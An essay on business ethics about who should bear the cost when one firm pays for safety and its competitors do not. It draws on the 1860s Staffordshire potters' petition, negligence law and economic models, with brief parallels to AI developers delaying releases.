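# Who should bear the cost when one firm pays for safety and its rivals do not

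## The problem of the firm that pays for safety alone

A firm's safety cost is the money it spends, or the income it forgoes, to make its products or methods less likely to harm people. Competitors that refuse this cost can sell for less or keep more of what they earn, and the careful firm may lose customers and profit and eventually go out of business. Who should bear the loss is a question in business ethics, though economists, lawyers and political philosophers have also worked on parts of it. One answer is that the firm must absorb the loss as part of behaving decently. Another is that the state owes the firm a rule that makes its rivals pay as well. British manufacturers were asking their government for such a rule in the 1860s.

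### The potters' memorial

Twenty-six firms that owned large Staffordshire potteries, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, sent the Home Secretary a memorial (a formal petition) asking for a law on child labour in their trade. The Children's Employment Commission printed the text in its *First Report of the Commissioners* (1863). The memorial is undated. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, places it at the beginning of 1863, while Hutchins and Harrison, in *A History Of Factory Legislation* (1911), think 1862 more likely. The earlier date fits better because the signatories also asked for a commission of inquiry, and one was already at work by 1863.

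According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, Lord Shaftesbury told the House of Lords in July 1863 that the Commission had found 11,000 children and young people between six and eighteen working in the Staffordshire potteries. They worked from half past six in the morning until half past six in the evening, and sometimes until eight or nine. Boys carried newly moulded ware into drying stoves in which a doctor had measured temperatures of 120, 130 and 148 degrees Fahrenheit. The signatories deplored the employment of children under ten and the damage it did. They wrote that a voluntary scheme would not stop it because "a portion only of the employers could be brought to consent".

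Marx cites the memorial in a footnote as proof that competition imposes "external coercive laws" on each capitalist, whatever his good or ill will. On his reading, competition prevented the potters from voluntarily limiting children's hours. But the passage he quotes concerns only the failure of an agreement among manufacturers. It does not show what would have happened to a single pottery that had stopped hiring eight-year-olds on its own.

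It seems that a single pottery could have prevented some of the harm. Hutchins and Harrison mention a master at Cobridge who had put in a stove that no boy needed to enter, and potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle where steam power had replaced the boys who turned the potter's wheel, to the owners' advantage. The adult potters, as well as rival firms, were an obstacle. In the Commons debate of 14 June 1864, recorded in Hansard as *Bill 55 Second Reading*, the minister H. A. Bruce explained that the potters themselves employed many of the boys, idled early in the week and then kept the children late to catch up. The manufacturers admitted that they could not correct this without risking a "tumult" and late orders. So Marx is probably right about part of the problem, but we cannot tell from the memorial how large a part.

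The firms had asked Parliament to forbid work in the potteries before the age of ten. The bill instead applied the half-time system of the existing Factory Acts, under which a child could start at eight but had to divide the day between work and school. Several members spoke against this on the manufacturers' behalf, and The Spectator of 18 June 1864 accused one of them, Lord Ingestre, of wanting to defeat the most useful part of the measure. Parliament passed *An act for the extension of the Factory Acts* on 25 July 1864. Three years later a manufacturer wrote to a Birmingham newspaper that nineteen-twentieths of the earthenware makers, himself included, had at first opposed the Act, and that the same proportion would now be unwilling to part with it. His figures are one man's estimate, but they suggest that it is too simple to say the industry asked for regulation. A few prominent firms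 asked for a rule, while most of the trade seems to have resisted the one Parliament offered and later come to support it.

### Acting, paying and asking for a rule

The potters' request mixes three questions. Must a pottery stop the harmful practice even if its rivals carry on? If so, must it bear the whole loss? And does the state owe it a law that binds its rivals?

A firm can have a duty to make something safe without having a duty to bear the full cost. An owner may have to replace a dangerous stove this year, even if it is fair for customers, taxpayers or the rest of the trade to help pay for it. Being free to ask for a law also doesn't give someone a right to one. Anybody may petition Parliament, and most petitioners have no grounds for complaint if it refuses.

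The two answers from which the problem starts, absorbing the loss and getting a rule, are also compatible. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary told the Commons on 11 June 1863 that he had received the Commission's first report two days earlier. The Act came more than thirteen months later. Perhaps a decent pottery had to keep small boys out of the stoves during those months and take the loss, but it might still have had a just complaint against Parliament for leaving it to compete on those terms. Whether the firm must absorb the loss and whether it can justly complain about the lack of a rule are separate questions, and answering yes or no to each gives four positions.

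| Must the firm absorb the loss for now? | Does the state owe it a rule? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The firm pays, and the state fails it for as long as no rule exists. |
| Yes | No | The loss is an ordinary cost of trading decently. The firm may lobby for a rule, but a refusal does not wrong it. |
| No | Yes | The firm may pass the cost on or hold back some of the spending until the rule comes. The state is the party in default. |
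| No | No | The spending is a gift. The firm may end it, and has no complaint against rivals who give nothing. |

Arguments about real firms tend to treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. A firm can prove that its rivals' conduct hurts it badly without showing that it may stop paying or that anyone else must step in. Its critics make the same mistake in reverse when they establish that the firm must pay regardless and conclude that the state need do nothing more.

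### What a firm can owe, and to whom

Which row a case belongs in depends first on the kind of duty the spending meets. A firm owes a duty of justice to particular people. If it fails in that duty, it wrongs them, they can complain on their own behalf, and in principle somebody may force the firm to comply. A pottery that sends a boy of seven into a stove at 130 degrees very plausibly wrongs him in this way. A duty of beneficence is a duty to help others, but it leaves the helper some choice about whom to help and when, and it usually ends where helping becomes too expensive. If the pottery's owner pays for a school in a nearby mining village and closes it in a bad year, he may have done less good than he should, but no particular child can say that he took something of hers. Supererogatory acts, such as spending the firm's last reserves to keep that school open, are good, but no duty requires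 them. The distinction matters a great deal when money is short, because being unable to afford it is often a fair reason for not helping someone but a poor reason for injuring them.

Philosophers disagree about whether a firm, as opposed to the people in it, can have duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* traces the dispute to Peter French, who argued from 1979 that a firm's internal decision procedures make it an agent that acts intentionally. Manuel Velasquez replied that a firm's members bring about everything it does, so the responsibility stays with them. The answer makes little difference to who should pay for safety. John Hasnas, who doubts that the dispute matters in general, points out that society can demand restitution from firms and regulate them even if they are not morally responsible. And "the firm must" can always be read as "the people who run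 the firm must". A duty to the owners does not excuse managers either. According to the encyclopedia, both those who think managers should serve shareholders and those who think they should balance the interests of everyone with a stake in the firm mean this within the limits of morality, which it says include duties of beneficence.

When a particular party owes a duty of justice to a particular person, that person has a claim against that party. The boy at the stove has a claim against the pottery. If he is also entitled to the protection of a law, he has a second claim, against Parliament. It does not follow that Wedgwood had a claim to the law too. Speakers in the 1864 debate drew on both ideas without separating them. Bruce cited the children's lungs, spines and schooling, while C. B. Adderley, a Staffordshire member, praised the Factory Act as "a protection of the good manufacturer against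 the bad". A state that refuses to pass a law may wrong the children, the careful manufacturers, both or neither.

### Five firms and a safety measure

An external cost is a cost of production that falls on people outside the transaction, so neither seller nor buyer has to count it. The usual example is smoke that drifts over a neighbour's washing. The pottery children worked in the trade and earned wages, as little as one shilling and sixpence a week at age nine, but an eight-year-old does not bargain over the risk of lung disease, and the damage to his health was not recorded in anyone's accounts.

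In a hypothetical industry, five firms of equal size make the same product. Each sells 100 units a year at a price of 100, and each unit costs 90 to make. Production puts outsiders at risk. A safety measure would cost 6 a unit and prevent 15 a unit in expected harm to them, without changing the product. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage worth 15,000 counts as 15. The measure is worth having overall because it prevents more harm than it costs, but the firm that pays for it receives none of that benefit.

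If only one of the five firms adopts the safety measure, it makes its product for 96 a unit while the other four make theirs for 90. If only one firm goes without, its cost is 90 and theirs is 96. Any firm therefore saves 6 a unit by going without, whatever the others do. If cost alone decides, none adopts the measure, and outsiders suffer harm of 15 a unit so that the firms can save 6.

This looks like a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up with a result they consider worse than one they could have reached together. It is one only if the firms would rather that all paid for safety than that none did. Owners who care nothing for outsiders are content with the result, so their case is only one of external cost. The twenty-six potters said in effect that they would prefer that all paid. They may not have wanted an edge over anybody, only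 an assurance that the others would stop too, which a minority of unwilling employers could deny them.

Agreements can fail even after everyone has joined. In 1871, when cotton was expensive, the cotton manufacturers of Blackburn agreed to shorten working time for a fixed period. Marx reports that the wealthier firms, which spun as well as wove, used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign. Their losses under the agreement, rather than concern for the workers' health, led them to support a limit on hours.

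A rule that binds all five firms stops any of them from saving 6 by going without the safety measure, but each firm still has to spend the 6. The measure uses up labour and materials, and customers or owners have to pay for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about firms that workers control. If their only trouble were competitive disadvantage, putting every firm under workers' control would cure it, but that cure fails if such firms are simply less productive. A careful firm's complaint can likewise combine the expense of the measure with the expense of being alone in paying for it, and a rule that makes everyone pay removes only the second.

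Until then the firm acts under partial compliance, meaning that some of those who share a duty meet it and others do not. Passing a law need not end this. Marx reports that after the Factory Act of 1833, some manufacturers obeyed it and repeatedly petitioned Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it. A law that covers only some firms is as bad as one that only some firms obey. The Commission considered regulating Birmingham's large factories but not its small workshops, and concluded that this would be unjust to the factories and would reward the worse abuses in the workshops.

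### The order of the judgements

Developers of the most capable AI systems are in a similar position today. Testing a model, securing it or delaying its release takes money and time, and a rival that does less may reach customers first. In 2026, some developers delayed models and asked governments for binding rules, much as the potters had.

Assessing such a firm's case, in pottery or in software, starts with the kind of duty its spending meets, because a firm that merely refrains from injuring people is not making the kind of sacrifice that earns gratitude or compensation. The next step is to work out how much the firm loses after counting its gains elsewhere, and how much harm its restraint prevents if a rival then supplies what it declined to sell. One can then ask whether the rivals' conduct excuses the firm from paying and, if not, how much of the loss it must absorb before it may stop.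 Whether the state owes a rule, and whether it owes it to the firm or to the people at risk, is a further judgement. So is the choice among possible rules, since a large firm can use a badly drawn one to shut out smaller competitors. The last question is what the firm must do in the meantime, which for the potters lasted more than a year.

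## Deciding whether the safety spending is owed or is a sacrifice

People can be generous only with what is theirs, so a firm that pays 6 a unit for safety while its four rivals pay nothing is being generous only if it was entitled to keep the 6. Anyone judging the firm's case has to begin by asking whether it was.

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath describes an epidemic of lead poisoning that swept Hungary in 1994, shortly after the country had privatised its food production. Doctors and scientists eventually traced it to paprika, which manufacturers were brightening with powdered old paint, much of which contained lead. The practice was so common that officials had to clear all the paprika in Hungary from the shops and destroy it. A manufacturer who left the paint out would have had duller paprika than his rivals and would probably have sold less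 of it. Yet hardly anyone would say that he had made a sacrifice for his customers, because he would have given up only the money he could have made by poisoning them.

### Where the baseline lies

People measure a loss against a baseline. The honest paprika maker earns less than his rivals, but no less than he could have earned without harming anyone. By the same reasoning, spending on safety is a sacrifice only if the firm was entitled to the profit from leaving the risk on outsiders. If outsiders have a right not to bear that risk, the firm was never entitled to that profit, and it stops wronging them by paying for safety.

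In the industry of five firms, a careless firm keeps 10 on each unit, while outsiders bear 15 in expected harm. If the firm had to compensate them, it would lose 5 per unit. With the safety measure, it earns 4 per unit, assuming the measure removes all the harm. The measure therefore costs the firm 6 per unit if careless firms pay nothing for the harm they do. If they must pay for it, the business is profitable only with the measure. This argument shows only that the cost must not stay with the outsiders. It does not settle how the firm, its customers and perhaps the taxpayer should divide it.

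This argument fits pollution best. Heath points out that a firm whose smoke drifts over its neighbours has not made production cheaper, even though it can charge less than its goods cost society. He classes threats to safety with pollution. The neighbours' loss is certain, they never agreed to it, and they get no share of the revenue. If the firm had bought their consent at a price they were happy with, they would have no grounds for complaint.

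In *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, Hasko von Kriegstein (2016) condemns "excessive" pollution because it imposes uncompensated costs on unwilling parties. The word "excessive" implies that some pollution is acceptable. Every bakery and delivery van pollutes the air a little, and few people think the neighbours have a right to stop them.

Small risks are a harder case. A van on its way to a customer might kill a pedestrian. If pedestrians had a right against every such risk, driving would be impermissible, and so would almost every other activity. Nien-hê Hsieh (2017), in *The Responsibilities and Role of Business in Relation to Society*, calls this the "problem of paralysis", a name he takes from Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff. People can therefore have a right only against some risks, presumably the unreasonable ones. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how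 likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what it would cost to avoid. The firm's cost therefore helps to determine what outsiders have a right to, so one can't establish the right first and infer from it that the cost is no sacrifice. The baseline argument still holds, but only after someone has shown on other grounds that the precaution was due. It then follows that the firm gave up nothing of its own.

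Risks of unknown size weaken the argument further. In the five-firm industry, an insurer would charge at least 15 a unit to take over the outsiders' risk, so it is reasonable to say that the careless firm has shifted a cost of about that size onto them. When nobody can estimate the probability, no insurer can work out a price, and it is unclear how much cost the firm has shifted, or whether it has shifted any.

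### Safety beyond what the law requires

Hsieh makes the most direct argument for a duty, which is that managers are people and people have a duty not to harm others, whatever one thinks business is for. Hsieh holds that this duty allows ordinary competition, even though a firm that wins customers takes them from somebody. If A and B both want to marry C, and C marries A, then A has deprived B of a hoped-for benefit but has done nothing wrong. Outselling a competitor is similar, while stealing from him, damaging his factory or tainting his products is not. On Hsieh's view, when safety spending prevents direct injury, managers owe it to the people they would otherwise injure, even if no law requires it.

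He is more cautious about protecting people from harm done by third parties. That task normally falls to states, which have authority and accountability that firms lack, though he doesn't deny that a firm may have to help someone whose important interests are threatened. So a firm that makes its own product safe and a firm that pays to protect the public from its rivals' products are not meeting the same duty, even if both call the expense safety spending.

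Heath's market failures approach starts from the purpose of markets. He argues that society lets firms pursue profit because competition over price steers labour and materials to where people most want them. This works only if prices include all the costs. Undercutting rivals by working more efficiently is like winning a race by training harder, whereas undercutting them by leaving costs on outsiders is like taking steroids, which also gives a runner an edge and forces the others to follow, but ruins the point of the race. Von Kriegstein says, roughly, that managers must therefore obey existing regulations and have a moral duty to comply with those that should exist. Legislators may have left a rule out because it would cost too much to enforce or because they hadn't got round to it, but neither reason gives a firm permission to do the harm.

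Heath would therefore require the safety measure, at a cost of 6 a unit, whether or not the law does. He accepts rivals' conduct at most as an excuse for leaving it out. If von Kriegstein is right, managers can't appeal to loyalty to the owners either. He argues that the duty not to exploit market failures binds shareholders first and that their managers inherit it, because people can't escape a moral duty by hiring an agent.

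This account is less clear about whom the careless firm wrongs. A reviewer of Heath's 2014 essay collection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as objecting to profits from market failure because they undermine the social benefits that justify profit-seeking. The neighbour who breathes the smoke seems almost incidental to that objection. Heath's standard of Pareto efficiency doesn't make her central either. Under that standard, a change is an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The safety measure makes the firm worse off by 6, so it fails unless the outsiders pay the firm to adopt it. They could afford to, since they would save 15, but hardly anyone thinks that people should have to buy their safety from those who endanger them.

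Jeffrey Moriarty has raised a general objection of this sort against Heath, and Charlie Blunden tries to answer it in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (2021). Blunden grants that correcting a market failure usually makes somebody worse off, but says the gain is that the resulting prices allow more exchanges that benefit both sides. That seems a fair defence of Heath's duties as a code for managers, but it doesn't establish who was entitled to what before the correction. That requires something like Hsieh's duty not to harm. Heath better explains why an act isn't permissible just because the law fails to forbid it, while Hsieh better explains why the injured person can complain on her own behalf.

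Abraham Singer thinks that Heath asks too little. As Blunden reports, Singer adds duties to make up for "justice failures", cases in which the state has not secured a morally desirable form of equality. Singer's own examples are political lobbying, hiring, taxes and wages, but his reasoning could be extended to safety. Suppose the five firms' works stand next to a poor district that the authorities have neglected, and the safety measure costs 20 a unit instead of 6. It would cost more than the 15 of harm it prevents, so there would be no efficiency reason to adopt it. Singer's reasoning might still require it, because the residents have already received less than they are owed.

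Blunden replies by dividing managers' duties by their effect on efficiency. Some have a dual justification because both efficiency and equality support them, and the measure costing 6 is presumably one of these. He would also accept duties he calls "market foreign", which serve equality without reducing efficiency. Duties that serve equality but reduce efficiency he calls "market antithetical", and the measure costing 20 belongs there. For these, he asks whether the state could help the same people more cheaply. Following Heath, he supposes that it costs the state 15 cents to collect a dollar in tax. Giving the residents 15 in compensation would then cost 17.25, which is less than 20. But he also cites estimates that start at 50 cents, and at that rate the same compensation would cost 22.50, making the firm's measure cheaper. Blunden admits that such questions are empirical, and he leaves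 it to democratic politics to decide how much efficiency to give up for equality. Residents might object that the comparison ignores their preference for avoiding lung damage over being compensated for it.

Sandberg and Walsh (2026) argue in *Between Ethics and Economics* that the same moral principles apply in the market as elsewhere, but less strictly. They justify this "moral leeway" on the grounds that competition tends to make a society more prosperous. A firm may ruin a competitor's livelihood in a way that a neighbour may not. But the leeway depends on the state and other institutions to limit the worst harms, and when the pursuit of profit does serious damage to human well-being, firms have a reason to go beyond their usual business. A safety cost that no law requires may therefore be optional where the danger is slight and the regulator competent, and obligatory where the danger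 is serious and the regulator is not competent. Contrary to what firms often argue, members of an unregulated dangerous trade have less leeway, because no regulator is there to limit the harm. Sandberg and Walsh's principle does not specify the point at which the leeway runs out.

Milton Friedman's rule looks the most permissive. Hsieh quotes two versions of it. In 1962 Friedman wrote that a business should increase its profits within the rules of the game, without deception or fraud. In 1970 he wrote that managers should make as much money as possible while conforming to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". The ban on fraud would have applied to the paprika makers. Emitting smoke involves no deception, so an unregulated polluter's duty to limit it would have to come from custom or from the wishes of the owners, whose money Friedman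 thinks managers may not spend on good causes of their own. Hsieh notes that most commentators ignore the reference to custom and read Friedman as requiring profit within the law. If one takes the reference seriously, what the rule requires depends largely on whose custom counts, because in an industry where none of the five firms pays for safety, the custom of the trade does not require it.

### What the courts ask of a careful firm

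American judges considered this appeal to custom in The T.J. Hooper (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges north from Virginia when they met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Other tugs on the route had heard radio warnings of the storm and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, but these two had no working receivers. Most tug owners did not supply any. Judge Learned Hand still held the two tugs' owners liable. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and he did not think custom should settle the matter, since a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

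Common practice is still evidence of what careful people do, and Hand accepted that the two usually coincide. But a firm that does more than its rivals may be doing only the legal minimum. The case also shows that the law requires more than compliance with statutes and regulations. No statute obliged the owners to carry a radio, but they were liable in negligence, the law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. So even a manager who wants only to obey the law has to work out what reasonable care demands.

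Hand gave a formula for this in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted some mooring lines in New York harbour, and a barge with a cargo of flour broke loose. It struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole below the waterline, and sank because nobody was on board to notice the leak. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for that. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. A precaution is due when

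B < P × L

He did not assign numbers to the letters, but concluded that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic.

In the five-firm industry, suppose P is 0.001 and L is 15,000, so P × L is 15. A measure with a burden of 6 is due, and a firm that omits it is negligent, but a measure with a burden of 20 is not due. Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm, since few precautions remove a danger altogether. If the measure with a burden of 6 only halves the risk, it prevents 7.5 of expected harm and is still due. If it removes 30% of the risk, it prevents 4.5 and is not due.

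For the same reason, a firm has to examine its precautions one at a time. Suppose it takes two that cost 6 each, and the first prevents 12 of expected harm and the second another 3. Together they cost 12 and prevent 15, so the package passes the test, but the firm would have passed with the first alone. If it asks for credit for spending 12, it is including 6 that it owed anyway.

The firm may leave out the measure costing 20 without being negligent, but outsiders then go on bearing costs of 15 a unit. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some unusually dangerous activities, the firm would have to compensate them however careful it had been. Heath's view seems to require something similar. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that if companies "fully internalized all costs" and charged their customers accordingly, nobody could ask more of them on behalf of the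 environment. A firm that skips the measure and pays nobody has not internalized all its costs. It may well owe outsiders the 15 even though it doesn't owe the precaution, and at a price of 100 it would then lose 5 on each unit.

A defender of rights will object to comparing the two figures. Someone who decides not to spend 20 protecting his own property against an expected loss of 15 keeps the saving and bears the risk himself, but when a firm makes the same decision about its neighbours, its owners and customers keep the 20 while the neighbours bear the risk of injury. The 15 is also an average. Out of every thousand units, on average one causes a loss of 15,000, which may fall on a single person. The objection is stronger if L reflects lost earnings, because an injury to a poor person then counts for less than the same injury to a rich one, and a firm could meet the test more cheaply by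 moving its dangerous work to a poor district.

Some weighing of costs against harms is unavoidable, because a ban on imposing any risk would forbid almost every activity. Hand's formula can be defended as a rule that benefits everyone over a lifetime, but only where people take turns benefiting from a risk and bearing it, as drivers and pedestrians do. The boys who carried ware into the Staffordshire drying stoves did not take turns with the people who bought the plates. It therefore seems best to treat the formula as a minimum. A firm owes at least the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, and it may owe some that cost more where the harm is death or lasting injury to people who gain little from the product.

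### Sorting the spending

A firm's safety spending has to be judged one measure at a time. The firm owes a measure to the people at risk if three conditions hold: the danger comes from the firm's own products, methods or research; those people have not freely accepted the risk in return for something; and the measure costs less than the harm it prevents, or somewhat more where the harm is grave. In these cases the baseline argument applies, and the firm makes no sacrifice by paying.

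If the danger comes from somewhere else, or the firm has already reduced its own risks to a level that wrongs nobody, any duty to spend more on safety is only a duty to help. The firm owes the spending if it can do some further good at a moderate cost. If the further good would cost more than a duty to help can reasonably demand, the spending is supererogatory, meaning that it goes beyond what the firm owes.

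The Cobridge master owed it to the children to install a stove that no boy needed to enter, if his old stove was injuring them and he could afford a new one. If he had then given the drawings to other potteries for free, he would have been helping children whom other employers endangered, and one might think a prosperous man should do at least that much. If he had sold his house to buy stoves for his competitors, he would have gone beyond any duty.

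The sorting is only as good as the estimates behind it. Keeping L at 15,000, the answer changes with P as follows.

| Estimate of P | P × L | Is a precaution due at 6? | Is a precaution due at 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100 | 150 | Yes | Yes |

An old industry can often narrow the range of risk estimates by counting past accidents. Developers of advanced AI have no comparable record for the worst outcomes they worry about, and they disagree about both the probability and the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could remove a danger by delaying a model for two months at a cost of 60 million, and that the harm would be 100 billion if it occurred. One adviser puts the probability of harm at 1 in 100. On that estimate the expected harm is 1 billion, and the developer plainly owes the delay. Another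 adviser puts the probability at 1 in 100,000, which reduces the expected harm to 1 million and makes the delay look like an extravagant sacrifice.

Averaging the estimates does not settle the dispute. If the developer gives both advisers equal credence, P comes to about 1 in 200 and the expected harm to about 500 million, so it should delay. But the higher estimate accounts for nearly all of that result. By this method, anyone could make almost any precaution obligatory by proposing a large enough disaster and insisting that it had some small chance of happening. The tug owners could judge their risk from past storms, but a new kind of accident has no such record. A firm that ignores every estimate it can't confirm will take no precautions against such an accident until the first one has happened.

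The firm's own estimate of the risk also deserves some suspicion. Heath observes that managers are usually best placed to tell whether they have really lowered a cost or only passed it to others. But they profit from concluding that the risk is small, and outsiders can seldom check. This favours precautions that improve the estimate. If an evaluation costing half a million would find the fault early enough to correct it at little further expense, it passes even on the second adviser's figures, and the developer owes it to the people at risk whichever adviser is right. It is harder to tell whether the developer owes them the delay. It does if the probability is above 6 in 10,000, but until someone can establish whether it is, a developer who calls the delay a duty and a rival who calls it charity may both be reasoning correctly from what they believe.

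## Measuring what the firm loses and what its sacrifice prevents

A firm that wants relief from the cost of its safety spending has to show how much it loses, whether that spending is a duty or a gift. It should also show how much harm the spending prevents, because the harm continues when customers switch to a careless rival. A firm that raises its price to protect its profit usually loses some customers and so prevents less harm.

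### The sums for a firm acting alone

With no safety measure, each firm in the five-firm industry earns 10 on each of its 100 units, or 1,000 a year, and outsiders bear 7,500 in expected harm. If all five firms adopt the measure at 6 a unit, and the price rises to 106 and demand doesn't fall, each firm still earns 1,000. Buyers together pay 3,000 more, and outsiders avoid the 7,500 in harm, again assuming the measure removes all of it.

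Suppose instead that one firm adopts the measure alone. At a price of 100, it earns 4 a unit, or 400 in total, and prevents 1,500 of harm. At 106, it earns 10 a unit again, but if half its customers go to rivals, it sells only 50 units and earns 500. It then prevents only 750 of harm, because the customers who left now buy units made without the measure. A price in between may be more profitable. If 70 customers stayed at 104, the firm would earn 560 and prevent 1,050 of harm.

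| What happens | Units the firm sells | Its yearly profit | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm adopts the measure | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| All five adopt it and charge 106 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| One firm adopts it and charges 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,500 |
| One firm adopts it and charges 104 | 70 | 560 | 1,050 |
| One firm adopts it and charges 106 | 50 | 500 | 750 |
| One firm adopts a measure costing 12 and charges 100 | 100 | −200 | 1,500 |

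If the firm charges 100 and says its rivals have cost it 600, it overstates the loss they caused. It could have earned 560, so competition forced only 440 of the loss on it. It gave up the other 160 to keep 30 customers from going elsewhere, which prevented a further 450 of harm and may well have been the best use of its money. If it cut its price to 99 and drew 20 customers away from careless rivals, it would earn 360 and prevent 1,800 of harm, giving up another 40 of profit to prevent another 300 of harm. The rivals might cut their prices too.

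Some of the loss may also be the expense of safety itself, which the firm would still bear if its rivals had to adopt the measure too. If every firm adopted it and each lost 10 customers at the higher price, each would earn 900 instead of 1,000, so 100 of the lone firm's loss would be due to the expense of safety.

If safety costs 12 a unit, the firm spends 102 to make a unit it sells for 100, and it loses 200 a year. The measure still costs less than the 15 of harm it prevents per unit, so Hand's formula still requires it. The firm could charge more, but only to customers who will pay extra for a product that is no better for them. Its sacrifice prevents 1,500 of harm a year for as long as somebody will finance it. Once its reserves run out and it closes, its customers go to the other four firms and the total harm returns to 7,500 a year.

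### What to check before believing the figure

The firm's loss is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned that year without the safety measure. Last year's accounts are a poor guide because other costs may have changed since. If higher fuel prices add 2 a unit to every firm's costs, they may account for 200 of a fall in profit that the firm blames on safety.

The next question is why the firm could not charge more. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, the working paper behind a 2015 article with Lan Yao, Bartling and Weber (2013) set up laboratory markets in which six sellers offered goods to five buyers over 24 rounds. One version of the product cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, while the other cost 10 points to make and harmed nobody. Both were worth the same to the buyer, so traders who cared only for themselves would have traded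 only the harmful version. Yet 44% of purchases were of the harmless one, and in the last six rounds buyers paid an average of 4.8 points more for it, so sellers recovered about half the cost of safety.

If buyers in the five-firm industry also covered half of the 6, the lone firm would lose 300 instead of 600, provided they all stayed. Many probably wouldn't, since more than half the purchases in the laboratory were of the harmful version. The participants were also mostly students, and they could prevent a certain loss of 60 points for 10, a better ratio than most safety measures offer. In another version of the experiment, buyers could find out which products did harm only by spending one point, and they did so just 42% of the time. A firm can hardly charge for safety that its customers can't see, so it matters whether they have been told about it.

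Careful firms may also save money elsewhere, since they face fewer claims for damages and may pay lower insurance premiums. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023), a theoretical study of competition and ethics, allows for the possibility that workers accept lower wages, and investors lower returns, to be associated with a more ethical firm. The paper assumes this rather than measuring it, so an assessor would want to see the firm's pay and staff turnover. Some of what a firm calls safety spending also goes to things it would have done anyway, such as tests that catch the faults its customers complain about.

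Together, these items can offset much of the loss. Suppose the lone firm could charge 2 more a unit without losing customers, saves 1 a unit on claims and insurance, saves 50 a year on recruitment, and would have spent 1 of the 6 in any case. These total 450 and reduce the loss from 600 to 150. The firm gains or saves only 350 of the 450, since it would have spent the other 100 anyway. With a safety cost of 12, that 350 would turn a yearly loss of 200 into a profit of 150, and the firm could continue indefinitely.

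Delaying a product costs a firm money, even though no invoice records the loss. A firm that holds its product back for three months loses 250 of profit if customers never make up the missed purchases. If they buy later instead, the firm receives the same money three months late and loses little beyond interest and the wages it pays in the meantime. But if 20 of them sign five-year contracts with a rival, it loses 200 a year for five years, or 1,000. The cost of a delay therefore depends less on its length than on what customers do while they wait. A developer can exaggerate the cost by counting every postponed sale as lost, and its critics can understate it by ignoring the customers who never come back.

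### When a rival supplies what the firm declines to sell

The replacement effect is the tendency of rivals to supply whatever a careful firm declines to supply. It does not arise if the firm makes its product more safely and keeps its customers. If the firm stops selling, the harm it prevents depends on where its customers go. Suppose it withdraws its 100 units, each with an expected harm of 15, and gives up 1,000 of profit. If rivals make 80 of those units, the withdrawal prevents harm from 20 units, or 300. If they make all 100 equally safely, it prevents nothing. If they make all 100 less safely, with an expected harm of 20 a unit, it adds 500 to the harm.

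Firms that sell weapons to dictators argue this way, as do doctors who overprescribe opioids. Dewatripont and Tirole ask whether fiercer competition makes such conduct more common. In their model, each supplier chooses a price and a level of care, *a*. More care may raise its production cost, *c*. It may also make the product less attractive to buyers, as when a patient wants a drug that a careful doctor would refuse. The amount of money that would compensate buyers for this is φ, which falls as care increases if they like safety. Each unit's effect on social welfare is *W*, which improves with care, and α is the weight the supplier gives that effect relative to its own profit.

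Imagine that the supplier takes slightly more care and changes its price by just enough to keep its product as attractive as before. It keeps all its customers. On each unit it loses the extra production cost and the price cut, and its conscience gains α times the improvement in welfare. It goes on adding care until the two are equal, which gives the condition

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

where the dashes stand for the effect of a little more care. The number of customers does not appear, because it multiplies both sides and cancels out. Competition works through the number of customers a firm can attract at a given price, so it drops out too. Economists call this an irrelevance result.

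In the five-firm industry, buyers don't care about the measure, which costs 6 and prevents 15 in harm to outsiders. An owner adopts it if 15α is greater than 6, where α is the weight he gives that harm relative to his own profit. He therefore adopts it if α is above 40%, and this threshold would be the same with fifty rivals instead of four. In a fiercer market, a firm loses more customers when it becomes less attractive, but it also earns less profit on each one. For example, a firm that earns 10 per customer and would lose 10 customers stands to lose 100. If competition raised the number of lost customers to 50 but cut the profit per customer to 2, the loss would still be 100.

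The result holds only if suppliers are consequentialists who weigh the effects of their choices in proportion to how much they sell, the cost of extra care rises in step with output, and prices are free to move. The model fits less well when an owner refuses to do certain things on principle, whatever the scale. As the firm grows, it has more profit to gain from breaking the principle, but the owner gives the principle the same weight. Competition can therefore improve or worsen conduct, depending on whether it makes each firm smaller or larger.

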